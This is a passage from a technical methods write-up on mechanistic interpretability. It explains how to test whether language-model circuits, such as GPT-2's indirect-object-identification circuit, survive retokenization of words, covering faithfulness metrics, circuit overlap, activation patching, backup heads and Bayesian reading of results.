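The main metric should be the one from the original circuit study, such as the logit difference. Haklay and colleagues also check how often the circuit alone predicts the same next token as the full model, which helps when both names have become unlikely predictions.

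The researcher also has to decide which edges, or connections between components, stay active when the circuit is run alone. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, including edges that the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this with keeping only the selected edges. For the edges that all their conditions shared, the looser method raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest. Under the looser method, a circuit could seem to survive retokenization because of edges that are not part of it.

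### Matching positions

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the second "John" is the tenth token. If the researcher splits it into [J, ohn], the fragments occupy positions 10 and 11, and every later token shifts by one. The two fragments form the span that corresponds to the canonical token. The default counterpart of "John" is the last fragment, "ohn", because it is the first position where the model has processed the whole name.

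Many automatic methods decide once whether to keep each edge and apply that decision at every position, so their circuits run on prompts of any length. A circuit that specifies positions needs a way to match them across prompts of different lengths. Haklay and colleagues use a schema, which divides each prompt into spans with named roles. They designed it for prompts whose words differ in length, so "war" and "Black Plague" can both fill the role of subject. An edge between two spans represents all the edges between their tokens, and its importance is the sum of those edges' scores, averaged over the prompts. To run the circuit on a prompt, the researcher switches on all the token-level edges that the circuit's span-level edges represent. A canonical word and its split version can fill the same span.

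Summing scores over a span can hide an effect if one fragment contributes positively and another negatively. Haklay and colleagues measured this cancellation over whole IOI prompts in GPT-2 small. They ranked the edges once with cancellation and once without, and 17.1% of the top 1% of edges differed between the rankings. Only 3.9% differed when they used the same ranking method on different samples of prompts. Adding up the absolute scores as well can reveal effects that cancellation hides.

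Spans that are too large also cause problems. On the year-completion task, small circuits were less faithful when the schema treated the whole start year as one span than when it separated the century from the last two digits. But for a boundary-crossing segmentation such as [To, ken, s], the span has to cover the whole word.

The last fragment is not always the right counterpart. Some components may respond to the first fragment. Others may use the name only at the next token, because the text could still continue as "Johnson" after "ohn". The researcher can repeat the analysis with the first fragment, the whole span and the token after the word. If one of these works better, they should check it on new prompts, because the best of four options will look good partly by luck.

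### Retokenizing the clean and corrupted prompts together

Hanna and colleagues corrupt IOI prompts by changing the second "John" to a third name, such as "Sally". If the clean prompt contains [J, ohn], the corrupted prompt needs a two-token name in the same position, such as [S, ally] if the vocabulary has both tokens.

Seth and colleagues explain that common discovery methods subtract the corrupted activations from the clean ones position by position, so both prompts need the same number of tokens and the answer must come at the same position. By default, their software discards pairs that do not line up. Even when the lengths match, if only one prompt has unusual splits, the difference between the runs would reflect the segmentation as well as the name. The search could then pick out components that merely respond to split words.

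Corresponding fragments should differ between the two prompts too. If [J, ack] replaces [J, ohn], the first fragment is the same in both prompts, so patching it alone will have no effect. For mean ablation, the averages should come from prompts retokenized in the same pattern, because averages from canonical prompts would put whole-word activations at fragment positions.

### Running the old circuit on a new segmentation

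The faithfulness test keeps the circuit's edges active and ablates all the others. In Hanna and colleagues' version, the input to each component v is

Σ [ i_e z_u + (1 − i_e) z′_u ],

summed over every edge e that leads from an earlier component u to v. Here i_e is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not, z_u is u's output in the current run, and z′_u is its output on the corrupted prompt. If the circuit has no edges, this is the same as running the corrupted prompt.

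To compare results across segmentations, the researcher uses normalised faithfulness:

F = (circuit score − ablated score) / (full-model score − ablated score).

The ablated score is the score with every edge ablated. F is 1 if the circuit matches the full model and 0 if it does no better than the ablated model. The numbers in this example are invented, and the scores are average logit differences.

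| Run | Full model | Circuit alone | Ablated | Faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canonical | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Retokenized, circuit persists | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Retokenized, circuit collapses | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.13 |

In the second row, the circuit's score falls from 2.7 to 2.1, but the full model's score falls by the same amount. Dividing 2.1 by the canonical 3.0 would give 0.70, which wrongly counts the full model's loss against the circuit. When each circuit score is divided by the full model's score in the same row, the circuit keeps 97% of its canonical faithfulness in the second row and 14% in the third. The full model's retention is 80%, below the suggested 90%, so it should be reported with both results.

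All three scores need to be measured again for each segmentation. For example, the ablated score may not stay at 0 if splitting only "John" makes the model favour the unsplit name. Averaging the scores over prompts before dividing is also safer, because it keeps a few prompts with near-zero denominators from dominating F. Seth and colleagues' software marks F as invalid when the denominator is too small or has the wrong sign.

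A circuit found on single-token names can fail this test simply because it lacks the early components that join "J" to "ohn". Single-token names don't require those components, so the search may have left them out. The test then ablates them, and the rest of the circuit never receives the name.

A second version of the test avoids this by leaving every layer active up to the one where the split word converges with its canonical form. The researcher must recompute the canonical, retokenized and ablated scores with those layers active, so that their contribution isn't attributed to the circuit. This version is less strict, because some of the original circuit may lie in those layers. Reporting both versions shows how much the result depends on rebuilding the word from its pieces.

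### Finding the circuit again

The discovery test repeats the original search on retokenized prompts and compares the two sets of edges. If A is the canonical circuit and B the new one, their Jaccard overlap is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no edge in common.

The algorithm, its settings and the number of prompts should stay the same across segmentations. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one pruning threshold per model in every condition, so that different settings could not cause differences between circuits. Moving to the next threshold up or down changed the size of a circuit by a factor of two or three.

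A difference in size between two circuits limits their Jaccard overlap. If a canonical circuit of 200 edges lies entirely inside a retokenized circuit of 400, the overlap is only 0.5. Retokenized circuits may well be larger, since they may need extra components to rebuild words. The share of the canonical circuit's edges that reappear in the retokenized one, 100% in this example, is therefore a useful second measure.

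The overlap expected by chance also depends on circuit size. For two random circuits that each contain a fraction p of a model's edges, it is about p/(2 − p). This is 0.18 at 31% of the edges, the average for Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits in their smallest model, but only 0.01 at 2.8%, the average in their largest. The same overlap can therefore be close to chance in one model and well above it in another.

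### Why low overlap need not mean a different mechanism

Models often have backup paths. If either of two paths can carry the same information to a later component, removing one changes almost nothing. A search that removes edges one at a time will drop one path and then has to keep the other, and a tiny difference in scores can determine which. Retokenization could change which path the search keeps without changing what the model computes.

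Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this arrangement an OR gate. They show that the usual search, which replaces clean activations with corrupted ones, cannot recover all of its edges. The reverse search, which restores clean activations in a corrupted run, recovers the backup paths but misses some edges that work only in combination. Running both searches on both segmentations reduces the chance of mistaking an arbitrary choice between backups for a change of mechanism.

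Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits that show how much circuits vary when the task stays the same. Each prompt contains five tokens, a target, ten distracting tokens and then the first five again, and the model has to predict the target. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands in the training data and used a mixed sample as a fifth condition. They ran the circuit search three times per condition in each of five Pythia models.

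The table compares how much circuits overlap within a band and between bands. The last column gives the transfer efficiency of edges that the search selected in only one condition. The researchers added these edges to those shared by all five conditions and measured the gain in accuracy. Transfer efficiency is the average gain in the other conditions as a percentage of the gain in the condition where the edges were selected.

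| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Transfer efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

Circuits from different bands had an overlap of 0.366, close to the 0.385 for repeated searches within one band, so the low overlap between bands is little evidence of different mechanisms. The edges that seemed specialized for one band also helped almost as much on other bands. In Pythia-1.4b, the search selected only 21–27% of edges in all three extractions from a band, yet circuits from one extraction worked about as well on the data from another.

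To check that these tests can detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The model had to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from a memorized table after another. In six of the models, ablation confirmed that the rules used different components. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for different rules, and transfer efficiency between rules was about zero (−0.056). Overlap and transfer can therefore both fall sharply when mechanisms differ.

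The Pythia study used only whole-word tokens, so it shows how to interpret a low overlap but does not test split words. In Pythia-160m, removing the ten distracting tokens from the prompts produced circuits with an overlap of 0.539 with the originals, but transfer efficiency was still 96.7%. A large change in prompt length can therefore change many of the edges the search returns while leaving the mechanism intact.

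High overlap between circuits can also mislead. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on six tasks in five models. They then formed a task circuit from the components that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits. With one discovery method, the task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each prompt's circuit. But circuits for different tasks also had an average overlap of 0.56, and ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own.

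The result was reversed at the level of single neurons, where the circuits were much more specific to their tasks, but the task circuit covered a median of only 3.9% of each prompt's neurons. Two discovery methods applied to the same task gave component circuits with an overlap of 0.23. Changing the method between the canonical and retokenized searches could therefore lower the overlap more than retokenization does.

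Hanna and colleagues recommend testing each circuit on the other's task instead of relying on how much the circuits overlap. Their circuits for naming a word's category and for naming a capital's country shared many components, with an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. The equivalent test for retokenization is to run the canonical circuit on retokenized prompts and the retokenized circuit on canonical ones. The larger circuit will often transfer better simply because it contains more of the model.

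Researchers can also compare the importance of every edge, without first deciding which edges belong to the circuit. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, did this for gemma-2-2b on 64 kinds of addition problem, one for each combination of number lengths from one to eight digits. He ranked the edges for each kind and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. At a correlation cutoff of 0.6, the problems fell into about five families, such as those with a longer first number and those with a longer second number. At 0.4 they formed a single family, so the number of apparent mechanisms depends on the cutoff.

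A rank correlation over all edges also gives a lot of weight to edges that hardly matter. Hanna and colleagues compared two fast methods for estimating edge importance. The method whose full ranking agreed less with direct patching often found more faithful circuits, and it was better at identifying the few most important edges. A rank correlation is a useful addition to the Jaccard overlap, but it cannot replace the transfer tests.

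### Patching the end of a word

Cross-segmentation patching tests whether later layers can use a word's representation from either segmentation. The researcher runs the canonical prompt, stores the residual stream at "John" after a given layer, and writes it over the state at "ohn" in the retokenized run. Repeating this at each layer shows where the two states become interchangeable.

If the answer doesn't change, the states may be interchangeable, or the position may not matter at that layer. A patch that should change the answer can distinguish these cases. Suppose the retokenized prompt has "Mary" as its second name, split into [M, ary], so the right answer is "John". Replacing the state at "ary" with the state from a canonical "John" should switch the answer to "Mary". The researcher then repeats the patch with the state from a split "John", [J, ohn]. If both patches switch the answer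 equally often, the later layers can use the canonical state as well as the one from the split name. If neither patch switches it, the test doesn't show whether the states are interchangeable at that layer.

Bayat Makou and colleagues used the same comparison for frequency bands, patching the last position of the prompt. In the first three layers, the output never followed the patched-in state. At the best layer, it did so at least 94% of the time in the four larger models, and patches within a band and between bands differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. However, the best layer was late in every model, where the last position may already contain the answer. Patching there would then swap the answer without showing much about how the model computed it. Patching at the end of a word, well before the answer, is a better test of the steps in between.

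The patch leaves the state at "M" in place, and later heads can still attend to it. Patching the state from "ohn" into a canonical prompt avoids this, because the name has only one position there. This reverse patch should fail in the earliest layers and begin to work once the model has rebuilt the name.

In GPT-2 the residual stream also encodes position, and "ohn" is one position later than "John". Adding a word before the second "John" in the canonical prompt gives the two tokens the same position. If patching then works better, the position mismatch was part of the problem.

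### Attention spread over more positions

A head that gave 60% of its attention to "John" might give 20% to "J" and 40% to "ohn" after the word is split. Looking only at the last fragment would suggest that attention had fallen by a third, so the researcher should add up the weights over the span. But the total also rises when a word takes up more positions. If a head spreads its attention evenly over the 14 tokens of the IOI prompt, "John" receives 7%. With the split, there are 15 tokens and the two fragments together receive 13%. Splitting an unrelated word in the same way shows how much of an increase to expect.

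Attention weights alone don't show what a head contributes, because a head might attend strongly to the fragment "J" and copy nothing useful from it. A better measure is to multiply the weight on each fragment by the information the head copies from it, add the results, and calculate the sum's effect on the logit difference.

When "John" is split into "J" and "ohn", the head runs at both fragments. Ablating it only at "ohn" leaves it active at "J", so a small effect could mean that the head's contribution came from the first fragment. To check, the researcher can compare the effect of ablating the head at the last fragment alone with the effect of ablating it at both.

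### Answers of several tokens

Even with a canonical ending, a model that has read "Mary" as [M, ary] may begin its answer with "M" instead of the single token "Mary". A metric that looks only at the single token would count this as a failure. The solution is to score the answer as text, adding the probabilities of its possible segmentations:

P(Mary) = p([Mary]) + p(M) × p(ary | M) + …

The dots stand for any other ways to split the name. As an invented example, if "Mary" has probability 0.30, "M" has 0.20, and "ary" has 0.90 after "M", the total is 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.48. Using the probability of "M" alone for the second split would overestimate it, because the model might continue with "ark".

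The difference between log P(Mary) and log P(John) then replaces the logit difference. The two are equal when each name is a single token, so canonical scores stay comparable with earlier work as long as other segmentations of the names have negligible probability.

The year task needs a similar change if the model answers one digit at a time. For a start year of 1741, any ending from 42 to 99 is correct. The probability of a correct answer is the probability that the first digit is from 5 to 9, plus the probability that the first digit is 4 and the second is from 2 to 9. This assumes that the model always gives a second digit.

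When an answer spans several tokens, the circuit should have a separate score for each one. To choose "M", the model has to work out which name to give, but it can then produce "ary" by copying what followed "M" earlier in the prompt. The average score could therefore be high even if the circuit fails on "M".

### Comparison conditions

**Resampled canonical prompts** show how much the results vary without retokenization. The researcher draws new names, places and objects for the same templates and repeats the tests. Bayat Makou and colleagues calculated that they needed two to five extractions per condition to detect differences in overlap as small as the ones they found. Retokenization has changed the circuit's edges only if canonical and retokenized circuits overlap clearly less than canonical circuits overlap with each other.

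**Random sets of components** show what score a circuit of the same size would get by chance. Li and Subramani match their random sets to the circuit in size and type of component. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks are about 4% of the components but up to 41% of a circuit, so a set drawn without regard to type would consist almost entirely of attention heads. Seth and colleagues express the comparison as a z-score, which is the circuit's score minus the average random score, divided by the standard deviation of the random scores. The random sets need to run on the retokenized prompts too. Without that baseline, a faithfulness of 0.13 could be no better than chance or a weak remnant of the original circuit.

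Typos make the input unusual by changing its text. Jain and colleagues made typos by doubling a letter or replacing it with an adjacent one on the keyboard. For a circuit study, the typo should be in the word that the researcher would otherwise split, and should preferably produce the same number of tokens as the split. If the name occurs twice and the researcher splits both copies, both should have the same typo so that they still match.

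**Lengthened canonical prompts** control for the extra positions. If [J, ohn] adds one token, the matching prompt might read "When Mary and John went to the store, then John gave a drink to". This puts the second "John" at position 11, where "ohn" was, and the final "to" at position 15 in both prompts. The added word should not affect the answer, and the researcher can check that the full model's score has barely changed. For heavily split prompts, one neutral sentence at the start can match the total length, but not the position of every word.

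## What persistence and collapse show

Tests on a retokenized prompt show whether the model still does the task and whether the circuit still explains how. These two results have four possible combinations, each allowing a different conclusion.

| | Circuit persists | Circuit collapses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task kept | The circuit works with the new token boundaries, which is evidence that it is not tokenizer-bound. | The circuit may be tokenizer-bound, with the model solving the task another way. The test may also have missed the circuit's contribution. |
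| Task lost | The circuit may still do its part while another part of the model fails. The ablation may also make the circuit look better than it is. | Little follows about the circuit, because it may never have received a usable input. |

If the model can no longer do the task after retokenization, the faithfulness score is unreliable, so the researcher should check the circuit's own logit difference and whether its heads still attend to the same words.

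Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a circuit that kept working while the full model got worse. They changed the text of IOI prompts instead of the tokenization, adding sentences such as "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to". This repeats "Mary" as well as "John", so a circuit that works by ruling out the repeated name should fail.

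| Prompt | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit's success was partly an artefact of the ablation. In the isolated circuit, only the second "John" stayed connected to the heads that detect repetition, so the repeated "Mary" could not interfere. One head attended mainly to "John" in the isolated circuit but divided its attention between the two names in the full model. Ablation could also stop an unusual fragment from interfering with a circuit. Comparing each head's attention in the isolated circuit and the full model would show whether this had happened.

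A circuit can also keep its score under retokenization because it contains two mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, searched for one circuit on a mixture of addition problems and prompts about which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. A circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes. A circuit for copying words could likewise contain both token induction heads and concept induction heads, with the concept heads contributing more to the output when a word is split into more tokens. Ablating the circuit's components one at a time under both segmentations would show whether the same components matter in each.

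### Three hypotheses about a component

Suppose an attention head helps to copy the name "John", and still does so when the name is split into [J, ohn]. There are three hypotheses about what the head responds to:

- **Content:** it responds to what the word means or refers to, whatever its form.
- **Rebuilt token:** it responds to the representation that the single token "John" normally produces, which earlier layers have rebuilt from the fragments.
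- **Supplied tokens:** it responds to the particular tokens and positions in the input, so "J" followed by "ohn" is a different input from "John".

The table shows what each hypothesis predicts in its simplest form.

| Change to the input | Content | Rebuilt token | Supplied tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same word, split and rebuilt well | persists | persists | collapses |
| Same word, split and rebuilt badly | collapses | collapses | collapses |
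| Synonym or translation | persists | collapses | collapses |
| Word that has no single token | persists | collapses | collapses |

Persistence after a split counts against the supplied-tokens hypothesis, but the other two hypotheses predict it. The rebuilt-token hypothesis is a serious possibility because Yang and colleagues found signs that models rebuild canonical tokens from single characters and use them to answer. By the time a middle-layer head runs, the model may have turned [J, ohn] into nearly the same vector as it would produce for "John". A head tied to that vocabulary entry would then pass the retokenization test too.

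### Separating meaning from the rebuilt word

To separate the two remaining hypotheses, the researcher has to change the word but keep its meaning, most simply by using a synonym. If a component does the same job for "sofa" and "couch", it is not tied to either token.

Translation allows a stronger test because researchers can move a meaning between languages. Feucht and colleagues ran Llama-2-7b on a prompt that translated a word from Spanish to Italian, then patched the outputs of its concept induction heads into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. When the Spanish word meant "child", the model produced the Chinese word for "child", so the heads had carried over the meaning but not the language.

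Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested whether such a meaning depends on any one language's form. They gave Llama 2 7B prompts containing the word for "book" in several languages, took the state at the word's last token and averaged it across the prompts. They then inserted the average into a prompt that asked the model to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. When they inserted it from an early enough layer, the model answered with the Chinese word for "book". Averaging made the translations more accurate, whereas it should have produced an unusable mixture if the model kept a separate representation for each language's word.

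A component that responds to an English token could still pass a translation test, because the model may rebuild that token internally. Dumas and colleagues cite earlier work in which intermediate states decoded to English words even when neither the input nor the output was English.

Words that have no single token help test whether the model is rebuilding a single token from its pieces. Llama 2's vocabulary has no token for "northeastern", so there is no single token to rebuild. If a component treats this word like comparable single-token words, the strict rebuilt-token hypothesis is wrong. But the model may still have learned a representation of the whole written word, as Kaplan and colleagues' "inner lexicon" suggests. The researcher would still need synonyms to show that the component responds to meaning rather than to this learned word form.

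Names are a special case because they have few true synonyms. A researcher can test the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit on names that the tokenizer always splits. If the circuit still works, it is not limited to names that are single vocabulary entries. But the task only requires repeating the right name, so the circuit may not use any meaning beyond the name's identity.

### Other reasons for a collapse

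Circuits often fail on new prompts even without retokenization. Rai and colleagues wrote several versions of each of four tasks, changing the grammar, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each version and tested it on the others. They counted a transfer as a failure only if faithfulness fell by more than it varied when they resampled the test prompts. Out of 136 pairs of versions, the circuits transferred in both directions in 43, in one direction in 86 and in neither in 7. Overall, 63% of the individual transfers succeeded, but only 20 of 42 did on IOI. These changes altered the text, so the figures are only a loose guide to retokenization, but they show that a collapse is weak evidence until the researcher has ruled out other causes.

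The circuit may fail on a split word because the model did not rebuild the word from its fragments, a process called detokenization. To test this, the researcher can try several splits of the same word. If the circuit works on [sh, own], which Llama-2-7B rebuilds well, but fails on [show, n], which the model rebuilds badly, failed detokenization is the likely cause. If the circuit fails on both, this explanation becomes less likely. The researcher can also take a split that the circuit handles and prevent detokenization by blocking attention between the fragments in the early layers. If the circuit then fails in the same way as in the original collapse, that supports the explanation.

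Llama-3.1-8B could not reliably tell a split word from a misspelled one, so the circuit may be reacting to an apparent misspelling. Comparing the split with a real typo tests this. If the typo disturbs the circuit much less than the split, apparent misspelling is a poor explanation. If the two have similar effects, the cause is still unclear, because a typo also makes the word harder to rebuild. Splitting an unrelated word such as "store" can help separate these causes, because it makes the prompt look misspelled but leaves the name intact.

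Splitting "store" also moves the later tokens, so if the circuit breaks, either position or misspelling could be the cause. The lengthened canonical prompt can separate the two because it moves the later tokens without splitting any words. If the circuit breaks on this prompt too, position is the likely cause. If it breaks only when the word is split, misspelling is more likely.

**Attention is spread over the fragments.** A head that normally attends to "John" may divide its attention between "J" and "ohn", mixing a complete name with an incomplete one. The researcher can test this by moving all of the head's attention weight on "J" to "ohn". If the head's effect on the answer recovers, the spread of attention caused the loss.

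A head can seem to collapse under retokenization because the researcher measured the wrong fragment of a word. The right fragment depends on the type of head. Feucht and colleagues found that when Llama-2-7b was about to copy "windowpane", which its tokenizer splits into [window, p, ane], token induction heads attended to "window" and concept induction heads to "ane". If the researcher measures only the last fragment, a token head that now attends to the first will seem to have stopped working. The head is still copying, but it is tokenizer-bound because it follows the supplied tokens.

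A circuit may seem to collapse because backup components have taken over its function. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers ablate one layer of attention heads, a later layer appears to take over its function. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, where removing the three main name movers lowers the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. If splitting "John" weakened the main name movers in a similar way, the model would still perform the task while the circuit seemed to collapse. The main heads would be sensitive to the split, but the model could still be using the same method with different heads.

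### Finding the backups

Gong and colleagues look for backups by ablating each candidate head twice, once with the main name movers in place and once with them removed. A backup matters much more the second time. Ranking heads by this increase identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. A researcher could compare canonical and retokenized runs in the same way. If some heads matter more in the retokenized run, and adding them to the circuit restores its faithfulness, backups probably explain the collapse.

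*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures how much the rest of the model makes up for a missing head. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit difference directly, but ablating it lowers the total by only 0.2, other components have made up 0.3. If the total falls by more than 0.5, later components must have got worse, which the paper calls downstream breakage. For a split word, a researcher can likewise subtract the fall in the full model's logit difference from the fall in the name movers' direct contribution.

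Researchers disagree about whether backups really switch on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many of them are always active and normally push against the main signal. When that signal weakens, so does their opposition, which looks like a repair. They write such a component's contribution as

E = own + γλ.

Here λ is the strength of the main signal: 1 when it is intact, 0 when it is removed and −1 when it is reversed. The slope γ is fixed and negative for components that oppose the signal. On a true-or-false task in four models, 68 of the 81 directions tested (mostly the outputs of single neurons and similar units) had a slope reliably different from zero. Of the ten IOI heads that could be tested in GPT-2 small, seven fitted the equation, all with negative slopes.

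On this account, a split that only weakens the name movers would change the backups' contribution proportionately, and the model would not switch to a new route. Ahmad and colleagues did not test split words, but segmenting the same prompts in many ways would vary the strength of the name movers' signal. A steady change in the backups' contribution as that signal varies would fit their account, while a sudden jump would suggest that the backups switch on.

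### Restoring the word by patching

Cross-segmentation patching can show whether a collapse began before the circuit. The researcher copies the state for "John" from the canonical run into the retokenized run, just before the layer where the components of interest begin. If the components work again, they can function in a retokenized prompt when they receive the name in a usable form, so the collapse began before them. The patch cannot test heads in earlier layers.

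*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that a state copied from one layer includes the effects of all the layers before it. A successful patch therefore shows that something went wrong earlier, but not which component failed. Repeating the patch at successive layers narrows this down.

If the patch fails, the circuit may depend on the tokenization, but the fragment "J" or the shifted position could also be interfering. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a clean state may be incompatible with the context of the run it is patched into and recommends control patches with unrelated states. Here, the researcher could patch in the state for "Paul". If this restores the circuit as well as "John" does, the recovery came from removing the unusual fragment rather than from supplying the right name.

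A more serious objection to a successful patch is that the canonical state comes from a run in which "John" was one token, so it may carry that token's identity as well as the name. In that case, a tokenizer-bound head that responds only to the single token would recover too.

The researcher can answer this by taking the state from a run with a different split of the name, such as [Jo, hn], provided the model rebuilds the name well. That run never contains the token "John", so if its state restores the circuit, the single token isn't needed, and the original split probably failed because the model did not rebuild the name. If only the canonical state works, the circuit probably needs something only the single token supplies. A well-rebuilt split may still produce almost the same vector as the token, so this test can't show whether the circuit uses the name's content or a rebuilt token. For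 tasks about meaning, a state averaged over several languages, like the one Dumas and colleagues used, is a better choice.

Patches can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that interventions often put a network into states it doesn't normally produce, which can activate pathways it doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a dispute about patches that replace only part of an activation. Makelov and colleagues showed that such patches can work through a normally dormant pathway, while Wu and colleagues questioned how common this is. Copying the whole residual stream is somewhat safer because the model did produce that state, though on a different prompt. The researcher should still check that the later heads behave as they do in the canonical run, not only that the answer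 is right.

### Partial results and selected prompts

Jain and colleagues found that pretraining brings a model's states for different segmentations closer together but never makes them identical. Most circuits will therefore probably persist to some degree, which a pass-or-fail verdict doesn't measure. An average can also obscure differences between segmentations. A circuit that keeps 50% of its faithfulness might be half as effective on every segmentation, or fully effective on half of them and useless on the rest. The second pattern suggests that the model rebuilds some splits badly, so researchers should plot the results for each segmentation.

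The result of a circuit comparison can also depend on the faithfulness threshold. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared IOI circuits in a standard model and one trained to resist adversarial inputs. Both models needed the same number of edges to reach 85% faithfulness. To reach 90% or 95%, the adversarially trained model needed substantially fewer edges, but among small circuits, the standard model's were more faithful. A comparison between canonical and retokenized circuits could reverse in the same way, so it is better to report faithfulness at several circuit sizes.

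Researchers usually limit circuit studies to prompts or tasks that the model handles well. Ahmad and colleagues, for example, used only pairs of statements that the model judged correctly before any intervention. Selecting prompts by the model's performance under canonical tokenization is reasonable because it happens before the retokenization test. It is riskier to select prompts that the model still solves after retokenization, because the circuit helps determine which prompts those are.

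Suppose the circuit works on 60 of 100 retokenized prompts, and the model solves all 60. The model also solves 10 of the other 40 by another mechanism. The circuit then persists on 60% of all the prompts, but on 86% of the solved ones (60 of 70). Both figures are useful, but the second measures only how often the circuit works when the model succeeds, so the first is the one that describes how well the circuit works under retokenization in general.

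Choosing splits that the model rebuilds well makes failed detokenization less likely, but it also makes the later layers' input more like the input they get under canonical tokenization. If the two inputs are almost identical, persistence in those layers is nearly guaranteed, so it is weak evidence about what their components respond to.

### Putting probabilities on the evidence

The value of a result depends on how likely it was under each hypothesis. In this example, all the probabilities are invented. Before the test, a researcher thinks a circuit is equally likely to be conceptual or tokenizer-bound. "Conceptual" here covers both the content and rebuilt-token hypotheses. The researcher expects a conceptual circuit to persist with probability 0.8 and a tokenizer-bound one with probability 0.1. If the circuit persists, the probability that it is conceptual becomes

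(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.89.

If it collapses, the probability becomes

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.18.

The table shows how these conclusions change with the model and the segmentation.

| Situation | Chance that a conceptual circuit persists | Chance that a tokenizer-bound circuit persists | Probability of conceptual after persistence | Probability of conceptual after collapse |
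| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model repairs split words well | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| Model repairs split words poorly | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Splits often miss the boundaries that matter | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

When the model repairs words poorly, even a conceptual circuit will usually collapse, so a collapse lowers the probability that the circuit is conceptual only from 0.5 to 0.44. Refinements keep every canonical boundary, so they could produce the situation in the last row, where persistence is less convincing evidence of a conceptual circuit.

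When a collapse is uninformative, a follow-up test can help determine whether the circuit is conceptual or tokenizer-bound. Suppose the model repairs words poorly and the circuit has collapsed, leaving a 0.44 probability that it is conceptual. The researcher then patches in the state from a well-rebuilt split, expecting the patch to restore a conceptual circuit with probability 0.7 and a tokenizer-bound one with probability 0.1. If the patch restores the circuit, the probability that it is conceptual rises to 0.84. If the patch fails, the probability falls to 0.21.

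Results from different segmentations of the same word are not independent. Ten collapses in a model that repairs words poorly would lower the probability from 0.5 to 0.07 if each counted as separate evidence. But all ten could have the same cause, such as a rare name that the model cannot rebuild from any split, so testing more words helps more than testing more splits of the same word.

Persistence also leaves the relative probability of the content and rebuilt-token explanations unchanged. If the researcher starts with a probability of 0.25 for each of these and 0.5 for the supplied-token explanation, persistence at the original rates raises the first two to 0.44 each and lowers the third to 0.11.

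### Is invariance the right standard?

Retokenization tests whether a result stays the same when the token boundaries move, but not whether it depends on the text's content. If a component's result f is the same for every tokenization t of a string, it can be written as

f(t) = g(decode(t)),

where g is some function of the string. But g need not have anything to do with meaning. A component that detects the letters "bank" would pass perfectly, although it would respond in the same way to a river bank and a savings bank. Perfect invariance shows that a component depends on the text and not on its tokenization, which is a weaker claim than calling it conceptual.

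A component can also fail the invariance test and still use content. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did far better at adding ten-digit numbers when the digits were grouped from the right. Part of its arithmetic therefore depends on the grouping, but it may still have a general method for adding, just as a person who knows how to add can make mistakes when the columns are misaligned. Perfect invariance may not be desirable, because misspelled words often produce unusual token sequences, which can help a model recognize informal or careless writing.

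The errors a model makes after an ablation can be better evidence of meaning than invariance is. Feucht and colleagues compare their two copying routes to two routes in human reading, one through spelling and sound and one directly to meaning. They cite a patient with a brain injury who read CANARY as "parrot" and COLLEGE as "school". The patient had lost access to the spelling, but the mistakes show that the meaning was still available. When they ablated token induction heads in Llama-3-8b and asked the model to copy a Python loop, it made a similar error, writing the same computation as a more compact list comprehension.

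## Applying the control to known circuits and learned features

No published study appears to have run a known circuit on retokenized prompts or repeated a circuit search on them. The claims below about retokenized input are therefore predictions, based on the original studies' findings and on how models rebuild split words.

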